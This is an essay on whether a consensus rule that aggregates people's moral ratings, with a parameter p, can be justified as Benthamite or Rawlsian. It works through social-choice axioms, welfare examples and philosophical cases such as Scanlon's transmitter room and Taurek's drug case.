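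Mixing p = 2 with p = ∞ works without rescaling because the score at p = 2 is nearly flat around its minimum. A small move away from the mean barely raises that score, so even a slight benefit to the person furthest away justifies it. In the forest data this mixture reduces the largest disagreement from 4.57 to 4.00, while the average rises only from 1.20 to 1.21.

For p = 1 and p = ∞, rescaling expresses the average and the largest disagreement as multiples of their lowest possible values. The answer at p = 1 scores 1 for its average and 6/4 = 1.5 for its largest disagreement, a total of 2.5. The rescaled mixture scores about 1.08 + 1 = 2.08. The answer at p = ∞ scores about 2.89 + 1 = 3.89, the worst of the three.

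The researchers call the rescaled result balanced because each principle contributes about equally to the score. But dividing by the best possible value also fixes the trade-off between the principles, so that a rise in the average equal to 10 per cent of its best value exactly offsets a fall in the largest disagreement equal to 10 per cent of its own best value. Neither Bentham nor Rawls gives a reason for that trade-off, so a decision maker would have to defend it separately.

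Without rescaling, letting each party to a decision choose its own p could leave one party's choice with no effect. If one party chose p = 1 and an equally important party chose p = ∞, the seven recreationists' consensus would be the same as if the second party had not taken part.

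## Whether disagreeing with the consensus makes a person worse off

With the European, Dutch and Swedish data, researchers measured how far people's judgements were from a consensus. Bentham and Rawls were concerned with how well people's lives go. Anyone who wants to apply their names to values of p needs an argument that connects the two:

1. A person's loss from a consensus is the distance between their own judgement and the consensus.
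2. These losses are comparable between people, so a distance of 0.5 is the same loss for everybody.
3. Therefore the consensus with the smallest total distance is Bentham's optimum, and the consensus with the smallest maximum distance is Rawls's.

The literature on the consensus rule mostly takes step 1 for granted. Lera-Leri and colleagues treat the person furthest from the consensus as the "worst-off member of the society". Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define a person's "utility" as how close an agreement is to that person's own view.

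### What follows if disagreement is loss

If steps 1 and 2 are true and each person gives a single judgement, step 3 follows exactly. Let wᵢ be the welfare of person i, and let c be the welfare of somebody whose judgement matches the consensus perfectly. Then

wᵢ = c − |rᵢ − x|

For n people, total welfare is nc − Σᵢ |rᵢ − x|. The first term is fixed, so the x that gives the greatest total welfare is the one that gives the smallest total distance, as at p = 1. The lowest welfare is c minus the largest distance, so maximin selects the x with the smallest maximum distance, as at p = ∞. (With several judgements per person, the result for p = 1 still holds. The result for p = ∞ holds only if the rule adds up each person's distances before looking for the largest.)

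Using the same constant c for everyone also assumes that everyone who gets their way is equally well off. This assumption is harmless at p = 1, because even if c differs from person to person, the sum of the c's is fixed and the same x gives the greatest total. At p = ∞ it matters a great deal. Suppose one person has a c of 3 and everyone else has a c of 6 or more. Two numbers between −1 and 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the first person has the lowest welfare whatever the consensus is. Maximin would then set the consensus equal to that person's rating, wherever the midpoint was. Therefore, p = ∞ counts as Rawlsian only under a very strong version of step 1, in which people's welfare differs only because of their distance from the consensus.

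Step 2 is doubtful too, since some people use the ends of the scale more freely than others and some exaggerate. But if step 1 is false, the argument fails even if the ratings are honest and comparable.

### The car park and the bike lane

Salas-Molina and colleagues describe the cyclists in their example as the worst-off group, but the only fact they give about the two groups is that most people drive. People in a minority are not necessarily badly off. The cyclists might be well-paid commuters who live near the centre, and the poorest residents might travel by bus and gain nothing from either project.

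The example works if the cyclists are both poorer and further from the consensus. Suppose the 80 drivers all rate building the bike lane instead of the car park at −0.5, and the 20 cyclists all rate it at 1. At p = 1 the consensus is −0.5, which matches the drivers' rating and is 1.5 away from the cyclists'. At p = ∞ the consensus is 0.25, so the city builds the bike lane. Maximin also favours the bike lane with the welfare levels used earlier, 6 for drivers and 3 for cyclists.

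Now suppose the cyclists start with a welfare of 8 instead of 3, and everyone's rating stays the same. The car park would still raise the drivers' welfare from 6 to 7, and the bike lane would raise the cyclists' from 8 to 10. Maximin now favours the car park, because the drivers are the worst-off and only the car park helps them. The consensus at p = ∞ is still 0.25, because the rule doesn't take anyone's welfare into account, so the city still builds the bike lane.

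Ratings can also change while welfare stays the same. If the poorer cyclists are used to riding in traffic and rate the bike lane only 0.4, while one driver who dislikes cyclists rates it −1, the midpoint is −0.3. The city then builds the car park, although the cyclists need the bike lane as much as before.

### Ramps for people with restricted mobility

Abia Alonso and colleagues chose a better example for p = ∞, converting public stairs to ramps. This makes a great difference to people who cannot use stairs, but it benefits only a minority, so a vote on the budget would probably give it little support. They recommend p = ∞ for such decisions because it gives a minority's values as much influence as possible.

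Suppose 95 residents rate the ramps −0.1, because they would slightly prefer to spend the money elsewhere, and five wheelchair users rate them 1. The consensus is −0.1 at p = 1 and 0.45 at p = ∞, so the ramps get built only at p = ∞. The wheelchair users are furthest from the majority's view and also fare worst without the ramps. Someone who cannot enter a library has a strong reason to support a ramp, so strength of opinion is some guide to need.

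But one strong objection can break this match. If one of the 95 wants to preserve the historic steps and rates the ramps −1, the midpoint falls from 0.45 to 0, and the rule no longer supports building the ramps, because one person's aesthetic objection has cancelled the needs of five people. Even without this objector, the premise that disagreement is loss has a strange consequence at p = ∞. The consensus of 0.45 is 0.55 away from both the wheelchair users' rating and the other residents' rating, so everyone in the city would count as equally badly off, including 95 people whose only complaint is a slightly smaller budget for other things.

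The ramps also count against calling the rule at p = 1 Benthamite. If they would raise the welfare of each of the 5 wheelchair users by 4 and lower that of each of the other 95 residents by 0.05, the total gain is 20 and the total loss is 4.75. Bentham would build them, but the rule at p = 1 rejects them because most people's ratings are slightly negative. A utilitarian who knows how much each person stands to gain or lose can protect this minority without setting p = ∞.

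Abia Alonso and colleagues do not treat people with unusual judgements the same way in every example. For a citywide budget with high and representative participation, they recommend p = 1 to avoid giving too much influence to "small extremist factions". For the ramps, they want the outliers to have more influence. Both recommendations are sensible, but a faction and a group of wheelchair users can be equally far from everyone else. To choose between p = 1 and p = ∞, the city must already know which outliers have a serious need, which it cannot learn from the ratings. If it does know, it could give priority to access directly.

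### A comfortable extremist and a poor moderate

The person furthest from the consensus and the worst-off person can easily be on opposite sides of a question. Suppose a town will pay poor households a winter heating grant if the consensus is positive. A wealthy landlord opposes all public subsidies. A pensioner who struggles to heat her flat thinks the grant is mildly right, partly because she has learned to expect little and thinks others may need it more. Three other residents, with moderate incomes, support the grant.

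| Person | Rating | Distance at p = 1 | Distance at p = ∞ | Welfare with grant | Welfare without grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | −1 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Pensioner | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4 | 2 |
| Resident A | 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Resident B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 5.9 | 6 |
| Resident C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 5.9 | 6 |

The consensus is 0.3 at p = 1 and −0.25 at p = ∞, so the supposedly Rawlsian rule withholds the grant. This leaves the pensioner with a welfare of 2 instead of 4 and saves the landlord a tenth of a unit. Maximin would pay the grant. The Benthamite principle would too, since total welfare is 30.6 with the grant and 29 without it.

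In this case the rule at p = 1 gives the right answer on both principles, but only because most residents support the grant. If the three with moderate incomes had rated it −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, the median would be −0.2 and the town would not pay, although the welfare figures, and therefore Bentham's total, would be the same.

The landlord may suffer from living in a town that acts against his principles, but he would be the worst-off person in the table only if it left out almost everything else about his life. Even if his welfare were reduced by a full unit whenever the town pays the grant, it would still be 7.9, nearly twice the pensioner's.

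### What Bentham and Rawls would count

Bentham counted pleasures and pains, and a moral judgement is neither. He would include the distress that an action causes people who disapprove of it, but a person can rate an action −1 without being distressed by it. He also attacked the practice of approving or condemning actions merely because one feels disposed to, which he called the principle of sympathy and antipathy. He wanted people to judge actions by their effects on happiness instead. The consensus rule uses people's approval and disapproval as its only data, so at p = 1 it is closer to the practice he attacked than to his own procedure.

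Rawls, who compared people's shares of primary goods, was just as unwilling to treat an unsatisfied preference as a disadvantage. He imagined two people with equal incomes, one content with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He denied that the second person was entitled to more, because citizens can adjust their aims to what they can fairly expect to have. He likewise held that the strength of some citizens' opposition to another group's religion is not a reason to restrict that religion.

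An extreme judgement resembles an expensive taste, since the consensus has to move a long way to satisfy it. At p = ∞, the rule puts the consensus as close as it can to both of the most extreme judgements. Rawls would have asked instead whether the people who hold those judgements lack liberties, opportunities or income.

A modern utilitarian might defend the premise by defining welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, whatever they are about. A person who wants the world to follow her moral judgements is then worse off, by definition, when it does not. But people often make moral judgements against their own interests. Suppose a doctor supports a tax that would cost her £5,000 a year, and rates it 0.9. On this definition the tax would make her better off, and it would be nearly impossible for her to sacrifice her own welfare for a moral cause. The rule would also count her as a supporter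 and ignore her £5,000 loss, while fully counting the same loss to a selfish neighbour who rated the tax −0.9.

### Opinions about other people's lives

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued that even a utilitarian should leave some preferences out of the total. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are about what other people should have. Dworkin's example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may have a personal preference for the policy because it improves his own chances of a place. He may also have an external preference for it, out of contempt for black people. Moral disapproval of other people's conduct is also an external preference, as is the kindly wish that people like oneself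 should do well.

Most judgements that the consensus rule combines are external. Europeans who rated homosexual couples as parents, for example, were mostly rating families they would never belong to. Under Dworkin's proposal, almost none of these ratings could count as a gain or loss for anyone.

Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is "a form of double counting", because a person's prospects would then depend on other people's respect or affection for him as well as on their competing needs. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences undercounts, since it ignores part of what some people want. Chang agrees with Hart. Counting each preference once seems like double counting only to someone who has already decided that external preferences should not count.

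Dworkin also argued that a utilitarian cannot consistently treat a Nazi's political preference as one more desire to satisfy. Utilitarianism gives everybody's preferences equal weight, while a Nazi wants some people's preferences to count for less, so a utilitarian must regard the Nazi's theory as false. Chang finds Dworkin's argument too strong as a matter of logic. A utilitarian can think a belief false, try to talk people out of it, and still count their disappointment when they do not get their way. The argument would also exclude the preferences of people who follow Rawls, whose theory contradicts utilitarianism too.

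Chang nevertheless agrees that external preferences should not count, because otherwise the right policy would depend on how common and intense people's political beliefs are, making the utilitarian partly a "political pollster". Giving these preferences less weight would not solve the problem. However small the weight, the preferences of a large enough majority of bigots could still outweigh the suffering of a small enough minority.

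Harsanyi, whose theorem is the best modern argument for the Benthamite principle, excluded fewer preferences than Dworkin did. He left out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but kept people's concern for their families and friends. He also separated personal preferences from moral preferences, which people form when they try to give everyone's interests the same weight. Only personal preferences go into his total, because a moral preference is a person's view of what that total recommends. A sincere rating of an action as right or wrong is a moral preference. Using it to measure the rater's own welfare would replace the facts that are supposed to answer the moral question with people's answers to it.

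Choosing a value of p cannot exclude prejudice from the consensus. Chang takes a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority find the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority rate expelling the minority 0.6 and the minority rate it −1, the consensus is 0.6 at p = 1 and −0.2 at p = ∞, so the higher p protects the minority. But in a tolerant town where one bigot rates the expulsion 1 and everyone else rates it −1, raising p to infinity moves the consensus from −1 to 0. The rule then treats a plainly wrong action as morally neutral because of one person's malice.

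### The burden of living under rules one rejects

The best defence of the premise is that, although ratings do not fully measure welfare, being governed by rules one rejects is a burden in itself. A person who thinks an action is wrong may feel complicit when a public machine performs it in her name, or alienated from a society that approves of it.

Survey research gives some support to the idea that disagreeing with the consensus makes a person worse off. Bahng, in *The story of fitting in*, used answers from 94,278 residents of 64 nations and found that, within countries, how well people's values fitted the national average predicted their well-being. Hanel, Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, in *When Reality Meets Perception*, examined religiosity among 10,195 people in 24 countries. People tended to report higher psychological and physical well-being when their own religiosity matched both their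 country's actual religiosity and their perception of it. Only the match with actual religiosity was related to greater life satisfaction.

The effect depends on the value, however. In data on 54,673 people from 29 countries, people who valued achievement, power or security reported higher well-being when those around them shared these values, but people who valued self-direction, stimulation or hedonism reported lower well-being when those around them shared theirs. For the second group, being closer to the average went with being worse off, the opposite of what the premise implies.

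These correlations also concern how people's views compare with their neighbours' views, not with the rules that govern them. A religious person in a religious country may be happier because she has a congregation and friends who share her faith, and a machine's consensus would provide neither. The surveys make it plausible that disagreement is one burden among many, but they do not show that the burden increases in proportion to a person's distance from the consensus, or that it is large enough to determine who is worst off.

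When disagreeing with the consensus places a heavy burden on someone, changing the consensus is often a poor remedy. Suppose a hospital's system recommends treatments, and a patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions rates them −1. Giving her a transfusion against her will would be a grave wrong, but the obvious solution is to let her refuse. Slightly lowering the rating of transfusions for everybody would not help her. Another member of her religion who rates transfusions −1 for all patients is just as far from the consensus but has a much weaker complaint.

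A defender could also drop the claim about welfare and argue that the aim is fair representation. On this view, the distance between a person's judgement and the consensus measures how badly the consensus represents that person, whether or not it makes their life worse. The rule at p = 1 minimises total misrepresentation, and the rule at p = ∞ minimises the misrepresentation of whoever is represented worst. Fair representation is a reasonable aim for a machine that acts on behalf of a whole population, because a citizen can fairly object if a system meant to reflect everyone's values ignores hers, even if she is well off.

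This defence makes sense of the formula, but the philosophers' arguments don't support it. Harsanyi's observer and Rawls's parties choose between lives they might have to lead, not between degrees of agreement with a published number. Rawls secured political representation through equal liberties such as the vote, and he did not require outcomes to be equally close to every opinion. The midpoint is also a strange ideal of representation, since it depends only on the two most extreme opinions.

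### Judgements as evidence

All of these defences treat a judgement as something that a good consensus should satisfy or represent. A judgement could instead be evidence about whether an action is right. If so, the machine should aim for the answer most likely to be correct, and that answer's distance from anyone's judgement does not matter in itself.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a group's judgement in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and errs independently of the others, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter has a 60 per cent chance, the majority in a group of five is right about 68 per cent of the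 time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. When each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance falls towards zero as the group grows. In a group of five, it is right about 32 per cent of the time.

The theorem's support for majority voting does not depend on the majority's satisfaction mattering more than the minority's. It also gives no special protection to the person who disagrees most. When some people are more reliable than others, however, it can favour the minority. Suppose four people with a 60 per cent chance of being right approve of an action, and one person with a 90 per cent chance objects. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the objector's judgement gives odds of 9 to 1 that the action is wrong, while the other four judgements together give odds of 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, that it is right.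 The objector therefore has about a 64 per cent chance of being right, and a machine should follow him for that reason rather than because he has the most to lose.

For ratings on a scale, this approach gives p an entirely different meaning. Suppose there is a correct rating, x, and each person's rating differs from it by an independent error. If the probability of an error of size e is proportional to exp(−(e/s)^p), where s sets the typical size of errors, then multiplying the probabilities for all the people gives a result proportional to

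exp(−Σᵢ |rᵢ − x|^p / s^p)

This is highest where the sum of the distances, each raised to the power p, is lowest, so the most likely value of x is the consensus for that p. The median is best if large errors are fairly common (p = 1), and the mean is best if errors follow a bell curve (p = 2). As p goes to infinity, errors become equally likely up to a fixed limit and impossible beyond it, and the midpoint is the centre of the values that fit the ratings.

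On this interpretation, choosing p is a factual question about how people make mistakes and has nothing to do with Bentham or Rawls. If large mistakes are fairly common, the objector's −0.8 should have little effect on the answer. If no one can be wrong by more than a certain amount, the −0.8 is very informative.

The two interpretations also require different responses when someone's judgement contains an error. Suppose the resident who rates the ramps −1 believes they would cost ten times their real price. The city should correct the mistake or disregard the rating if it treats the rating as evidence, but if the rating measures his welfare, it counts in full for as long as he holds that belief. The philosopher Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, thought it would be "rather eccentric" for a utilitarian to include his judgement as an ingredient in a judgement about social welfare. It is much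 less strange to consult that judgement as evidence.

But the evidential view also makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that people make independent errors. People who share a newspaper, a church or a prejudice do not, so a million similar judgements may provide little more evidence than a few. It also assumes that there is a correct answer to find. This is plausible for whether a ramp would help wheelchair users, and perhaps for whether cruelty is wrong. But black and white may each be the right colour to wear to a funeral in cultures where it is customary, and averaging the two judgements would not give a more accurate answer.

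## Whether many small losses can outweigh one large loss

A machine with reliable figures for how well each person's life would go under every option would no longer need moral judgements as a stand-in for welfare. It would still need a principle for choosing, because the option with the greatest total welfare may not be the best one for the worst-off. Economists have worked out exactly which assumptions the total-welfare principle and leximin share and on which they differ.

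### What total welfare and leximin share

In 1977 two economists, d'Aspremont and Gevers, in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, studied rules that take everyone's welfare under every option and return a ranking of the options. Total welfare and leximin both satisfy four of their conditions, which economists call axioms:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who has which level of welfare.
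- Strong Pareto: as in Harsanyi's theorem, an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how two options compare depends only on people's welfare under those two, whatever else is available.
- Separability: people whose welfare is the same under both options have no influence on how the two compare.

Maximin fails the last of these. Suppose Bob and Carol would have welfare levels of 5 and 6 under the first plan, and 4 and 9 under the second, while Ann's welfare is the same under both. If Ann has 10, maximin ranks the first plan higher, because its lowest level is 5, compared with 4 under the second. If Ann has 2, maximin ranks the plans equally, although the choice does not affect her. In both cases, leximin ranks the first plan higher and total welfare ranks the second higher.

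### Hammond's equity axiom

The disagreement starts when one person's gain is another's loss. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proposed an equity axiom for the simplest such conflict, in which only two people have anything at stake and the same one is worse off under both options. The axiom requires that the option the worse-off person prefers be at least as good as the alternative, whatever the sizes of the gain and the loss. If Ann's welfare would rise from 2 to 2.1 and Bob's would fall from 9 to 4, the change does not make things worse under this axiom.

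Total welfare violates this axiom, since Bob loses 4.9 more than Ann gains. Leximin satisfies it, and d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that leximin is the only rule that satisfies a strict version of the axiom together with anonymity, strong Pareto and independence.

An axiom about two people has such drastic results because one can apply it repeatedly. Suppose Ann would gain 0.1 if each of a million people fell from 9 to 4. This change can be divided into a million steps, in each of which Ann gains a ten-millionth of a unit and one other person loses 5. Ann is the worse-off of the two throughout, so on the strict version every step is an improvement, and therefore the whole change is too. Anyone who always favours the worse-off of two people must therefore also favour a worse-off person over a million others.

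In a later survey, *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (2001), d'Aspremont and Gevers call this feature controversial because the axiom puts no limit on how much the better-off person may lose for each unit the other gains. They contrast it with the milder Pigou–Dalton principle. Under that principle, transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse. Leximin ranks such a transfer as an improvement, while a ranking by total welfare treats the outcomes before and after it as equally good.

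Amartya Sen looked for requirements of this milder kind in *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974). His Weak Equity Axiom concerns the division of a fixed income between two people, one of whom would be worse off than the other at any given income. It requires giving that person the larger share. Maximising total welfare can violate the axiom, as in Sen's example of a disabled person who receives the smaller share because he gets less welfare from each pound. Sen's two other axioms concern transfers of income and allow some trade-offs. Maximin can violate both, and leximin can violate the one about pairs of transfers. But Sen also proved that some rules satisfy all three axioms, so someone who thinks maximising total welfare is unfair to disabled people need not accept leximin.

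### Comparing levels and comparing gains

The two principles also rely on different facts about welfare. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol would have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 8.5 under option A, and 4 each under option B. d'Aspremont and Gevers use these figures in one of their proofs. Both principles favour B. The table shows what happens when the welfare scale changes.

| Scale | Option A | Option B | Totals | Lowest levels |
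|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 8.5 | 4, 4, 4 | 11.5 and 12 | 1 and 4 |
| Top of the scale stretched | 1, 2, 10 | 4, 4, 4 | 13 and 12 | 1 and 4 |
| Ann's and Bob's zero points moved by 10 | 11, 12, 8.5 | 14, 14, 4 | 31.5 and 32 | 8.5 and 4 |

Stretching the top of the scale keeps every level in the same order but changes the size of the gains, so total welfare switches from B to A while leximin still favours B. Moving Ann's and Bob's zero points keeps every gain the same but changes who is worst off, so leximin switches from B to A while total welfare still favours B. Total welfare requires only that different people's gains and losses be comparable, and leximin requires only that their levels be comparable.

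In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers also proved the converse. Any rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and independence, and does not compare people's welfare levels, must rank by total welfare. A small case shows the main idea of the proof. The lists (1, 5) and (3, 3) have the same total. If only gains matter, moving each person's zero point does not change the ranking, so we can subtract 1 from the first entry of both lists and 3 from the second. This gives (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are equally good by anonymity, so the original lists are equally good too. Similar steps work for any two lists with the same total.

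A rule that satisfies all four shared axioms but uses only comparisons between levels must be either leximin or its mirror image, leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off. Adding an axiom just strong enough to exclude leximax leaves only leximin.

If welfare levels cannot be compared between people, no one can identify who is worst off, so it is no surprise that the rule that survives this restriction, total welfare, ignores who that is. The 1977 paper concedes that the restriction builds in total welfare's indifference to distribution. It also accepts that, once any comparisons between people are possible, it is natural to assume that both levels and gains can be compared. These results therefore do not establish that Bentham and Rawls disagree only about what can be measured.

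Under that assumption, Gevers and Deschamps (1978) found in *Leximin and utilitarian rules* that only three kinds of rule satisfy strong Pareto, separability and a modest symmetry condition when there are at least three people: leximin, leximax, and rules that follow a weighted total whenever the weighted totals differ. Anonymity makes the weights equal. The axioms therefore rule out any compromise between Bentham and Rawls.

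Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (1978), showed that adding one more axiom, continuity, leaves total welfare as the only possible rule. Continuity rules out reversals in ranking caused by arbitrarily small changes in welfare. Leximin violates it. Leximin ranks levels of 2 and 9 above levels of 2 and 3, but if the second option's lowest level rises from 2 to 2.000001, it ranks the second option higher. A machine applying leximin to estimates would therefore make important choices based on differences far smaller than its errors.

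This counts against using leximin with uncertain figures, but it does not refute the principle. Absolute priority for the worst-off means that even a tiny difference to them comes first, so a Rawlsian has no reason to accept continuity as a starting assumption. In Maskin's comparison, each principle fails a condition that the other meets, since leximin lacks continuity and total welfare lacks Hammond's equity.

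### What a rating from −1 to 1 assumes

Using a common rating scale assumes that both levels and gaps can be compared between people. A rating of −0.8 must mean stronger disapproval than somebody else's −0.4, and a disagreement of 0.5 must be equally large for everybody. Zero must also mark the same point between right and wrong for everyone.

The consensus rule needs the opposite comparisons from the philosophers' principles: its supposedly Benthamite version (p = 1) needs only levels, and its supposedly Rawlsian version (p = ∞) needs gaps. With an odd number of people of equal weight, the consensus at p = 1 is the median, which depends only on the order of the ratings. If we cubed all five ratings in the running example, the median would go from 0.3 to 0.027, which is still the third person's rating. The midpoint at p = ∞ depends on the sizes of the gaps, so it would go from −0.15 to about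 −0.19, whereas the cube of −0.15 is about −0.003.

Fixing the ends of a scale does not make its units comparable. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's welfare so that their worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1, then adds up the results. d'Aspremont and Gevers report Kenneth Arrow's objection that adding an option everyone considers worst can change the ranking of the best ones. Ratings have the same weakness if people reserve −1 for the worst action on the list. Someone might rate a white lie −1 in a survey about manners, and −0.1 in a survey that also mentions torture.

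### Two kinds of consistency

Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, trace the disagreement to how a group should act under uncertainty. They compare total welfare with maximin rather than leximin, and study which options a rule selects rather than how it ranks all of them. The two principles share four axioms. A rule must always select at least one option and treat everybody alike. If some options are at least as good as all others for everybody, it must select from among them. Finally, small changes in welfare must not cause sudden reversals. Maximin meets this last condition in this setting because it may select several tied options.

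They add a consistency axiom for cases where the rule would select the same option whatever happens. In their example, Jeremy and John must decide whether to work in a laboratory or a café, and how much they would enjoy each place depends on the weather. Suppose their welfare is as follows, with Jeremy's first.

| | Laboratory | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3, 3 | 10, 2 |
| Rain | 3, 3 | 2, 10 |
| Average, if each is equally likely | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
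| Each person's worst case | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Total welfare favours the café in either weather and also in expected welfare. Maximin favours the laboratory in either weather but switches to the café when applied to expected welfare. It therefore violates the requirement that an option selected in every circumstance should also be selected before anyone knows the circumstances. Total welfare violates this requirement if each person considers only their own worst case instead of their expected welfare, because it then switches to the laboratory.

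Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos proved that total welfare is the only rule that satisfies the four shared axioms and consistency about averages, and that maximin is the only rule that satisfies the same four axioms and consistency about worst cases. The two proofs are almost the same, except that one uses a sum where the other uses a minimum.

The first consistency axiom seems better supported. The average describes what both men can expect, but the worst case of 2 for each at the café can't happen to both at once, because Jeremy's occurs when it rains and John's when it is sunny. Someone who accepts Rawls's case against relying on probabilities might still prefer the second axiom, so the theorem clarifies Rawls's dispute with Harsanyi but does not resolve it. However, if Jeremy and John hold different beliefs about the weather, no rule can satisfy the other axioms together with a version of the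 first that lets each man use his own probabilities.

### The transmitter room

Whether to accept Hammond's axiom or continuity is a moral question, and philosophers have mostly approached it through cases. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones, a worker at a television station, is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and Jones's injuries will get no worse if they wait.

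If the hour of shocks would reduce Jones's welfare by 10 units and the interruption would reduce each viewer's by 0.001, leaving him there results in more total welfare once more than 10,000 people are watching. Scanlon thought Jones should be freed at once, however many people are watching. In Scanlon's view, a principle must be one that no individual could reasonably reject. Each viewer can object only on their own behalf, and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's.

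Scanlon's example is a strong case against adding up welfare without limit, but it does not support leximin, because his verdict depends on how much a person stands to lose and leximin depends on how badly off a person ends up. Suppose welfare means how well a person's whole life goes, and Jones has a good life even with an hour of agony in it. Among many millions of viewers, there will be somebody whose life is far worse and for whom the match is a rare pleasure. Leximin would protect that viewer's 0.001 of welfare and leave Jones in agony.

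The consensus rule at p = ∞ minimises the largest disagreement, regardless of any other facts about the people who disagree. So if a disagreement counts as a complaint, the rule is closer to Scanlon's comparison of complaints than to Rawls's concern for the least advantaged.

### Whether numbers count at all

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek went further than Scanlon. He imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek would have tossed a coin to give all six an equal chance. His reason was that each of the five would lose only his own life, and nobody would suffer the loss of five lives. The same reasoning applies to pain, because a thousand mild headaches, each in a different person, do not give anyone a severe one.

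Two of the shared axioms are enough to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose we can save either Ann or Bob, and their lives have gone equally well. By anonymity, the two outcomes are equally good. If Carol would also survive when we save Bob, strong Pareto makes saving Bob and Carol better than saving Bob alone. It is therefore better than saving Ann. Taurek would have rejected the premises, since he doubted that one outcome can be better than another without being better for some particular person. But this is a high price. On his view, someone with a private boat who could save either one stranger or fifty would have no reason, from the numbers alone, to save the fifty. (He allowed that a public rescue service may be bound to go to the larger group, because it could justify that policy to everyone with a claim on its help.)

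Total welfare and leximin therefore both favour giving the drug to Taurek's five, if all six lives have gone equally well. Maximin is indifferent, because somebody dies in either case. A Rawlsian who accepts leximin can thus give weight to the number of people affected, but he denies that numbers can make up for a difference in how badly off people are.

Suppose one person will die unless a million others each have a mild headache for a day. Most people would save the life. Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that this judgement is hard to maintain. It seems worse for a large enough number of people to each lose a limb than for one person to die, and worse still for a much larger number to each suffer a slightly smaller harm. Repeating this step with smaller and smaller harms leads to the conclusion that some number of mild headaches is worse than a death. To avoid this conclusion,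 one must either reject one of the steps or deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Norcross also pointed out that governments allow driving speeds that save time and predictably kill people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a driver accepts a slightly higher risk of death for his own convenience and may well be better off overall, whereas Jones faces a certain harm and gains nothing from the broadcast. But refusing ever to trade a life for convenience, even when nobody knows whose life it will be, would require a very different transport policy.

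### Priority that is not absolute

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave prioritarianism its best-known statement in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. In the version that adds up square roots of welfare, a rise from 1 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 9, because each adds 1 to the sum.

Prioritarians still add, so many small losses can outweigh a large one. Suppose one person's welfare would fall from 9 to 4 unless a crowd, each with a welfare of 100, lost 0.001 apiece. If we add welfare itself, the crowd's losses outweigh the single loss once the crowd exceeds 5,000 people. If we add the square roots of welfare, it takes about 20,000. A steeper adjustment would raise the number again, but under any adjustment of this kind, the losses of a large enough audience would outweigh Jones's. This is the main objection to prioritarianism for anyone who shares Scanlon's view of the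 case.

The view also needs a more informative welfare scale than its rivals. Maskin first proves that overall value is a sum of adjusted welfare levels, which is compatible with prioritarianism. He then assumes that the ranking stays the same when everyone's welfare scale changes to the same new zero and unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The adjustment disappears only with this added assumption, which makes overall value the unadjusted sum of everyone's welfare.

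Prioritarians must reject that assumption. In the earlier example, the first outcome had levels of 9 and 1 and the second had 5 and 4. The second had the larger sum of square roots, 4.24 against 4. If we move the zero so that every level rises by 100, the first has the larger sum, 20.49 against 20.44. A prioritarian who uses square roots therefore has to say which life counts as zero. Maskin allowed that this might sometimes make sense, and cited Sen's suggestion of a special point below which "misery dominates".

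In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne looked for another middle position, one that would give the worse-off more priority than total welfare does but less than leximin, without relying on sums that let small benefits accumulate.

### Limited aggregation

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defended a different compromise in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On his view, we should add up only people's relevant claims to help, meaning those that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. He based the comparison on what a person may reasonably put ahead of a stranger's life. Someone may refuse to give up an arm to save a stranger, but may not refuse to bear a headache. Enough lost arms can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

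This view matches most people's verdicts in both the Jones case and Taurek's case of the five. Its main difficulty arises when claims have three different strengths. Suppose a rescue team can go to only one of three places, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Place | People in danger | Strength of each claim | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
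| East | 1, of dying | 100 | 100 |
| North | 20, of losing an arm | 20 | 400 |
| West | 1,000, of breaking a finger | 5 | 5,000 |

Given only East and North, the team should go North, because the arms are relevant and have the greater total. Given only North and West, it should go West. Given only West and East, it should go East, because broken fingers are not relevant to a death. So for each place, there is another that the team should choose over it.

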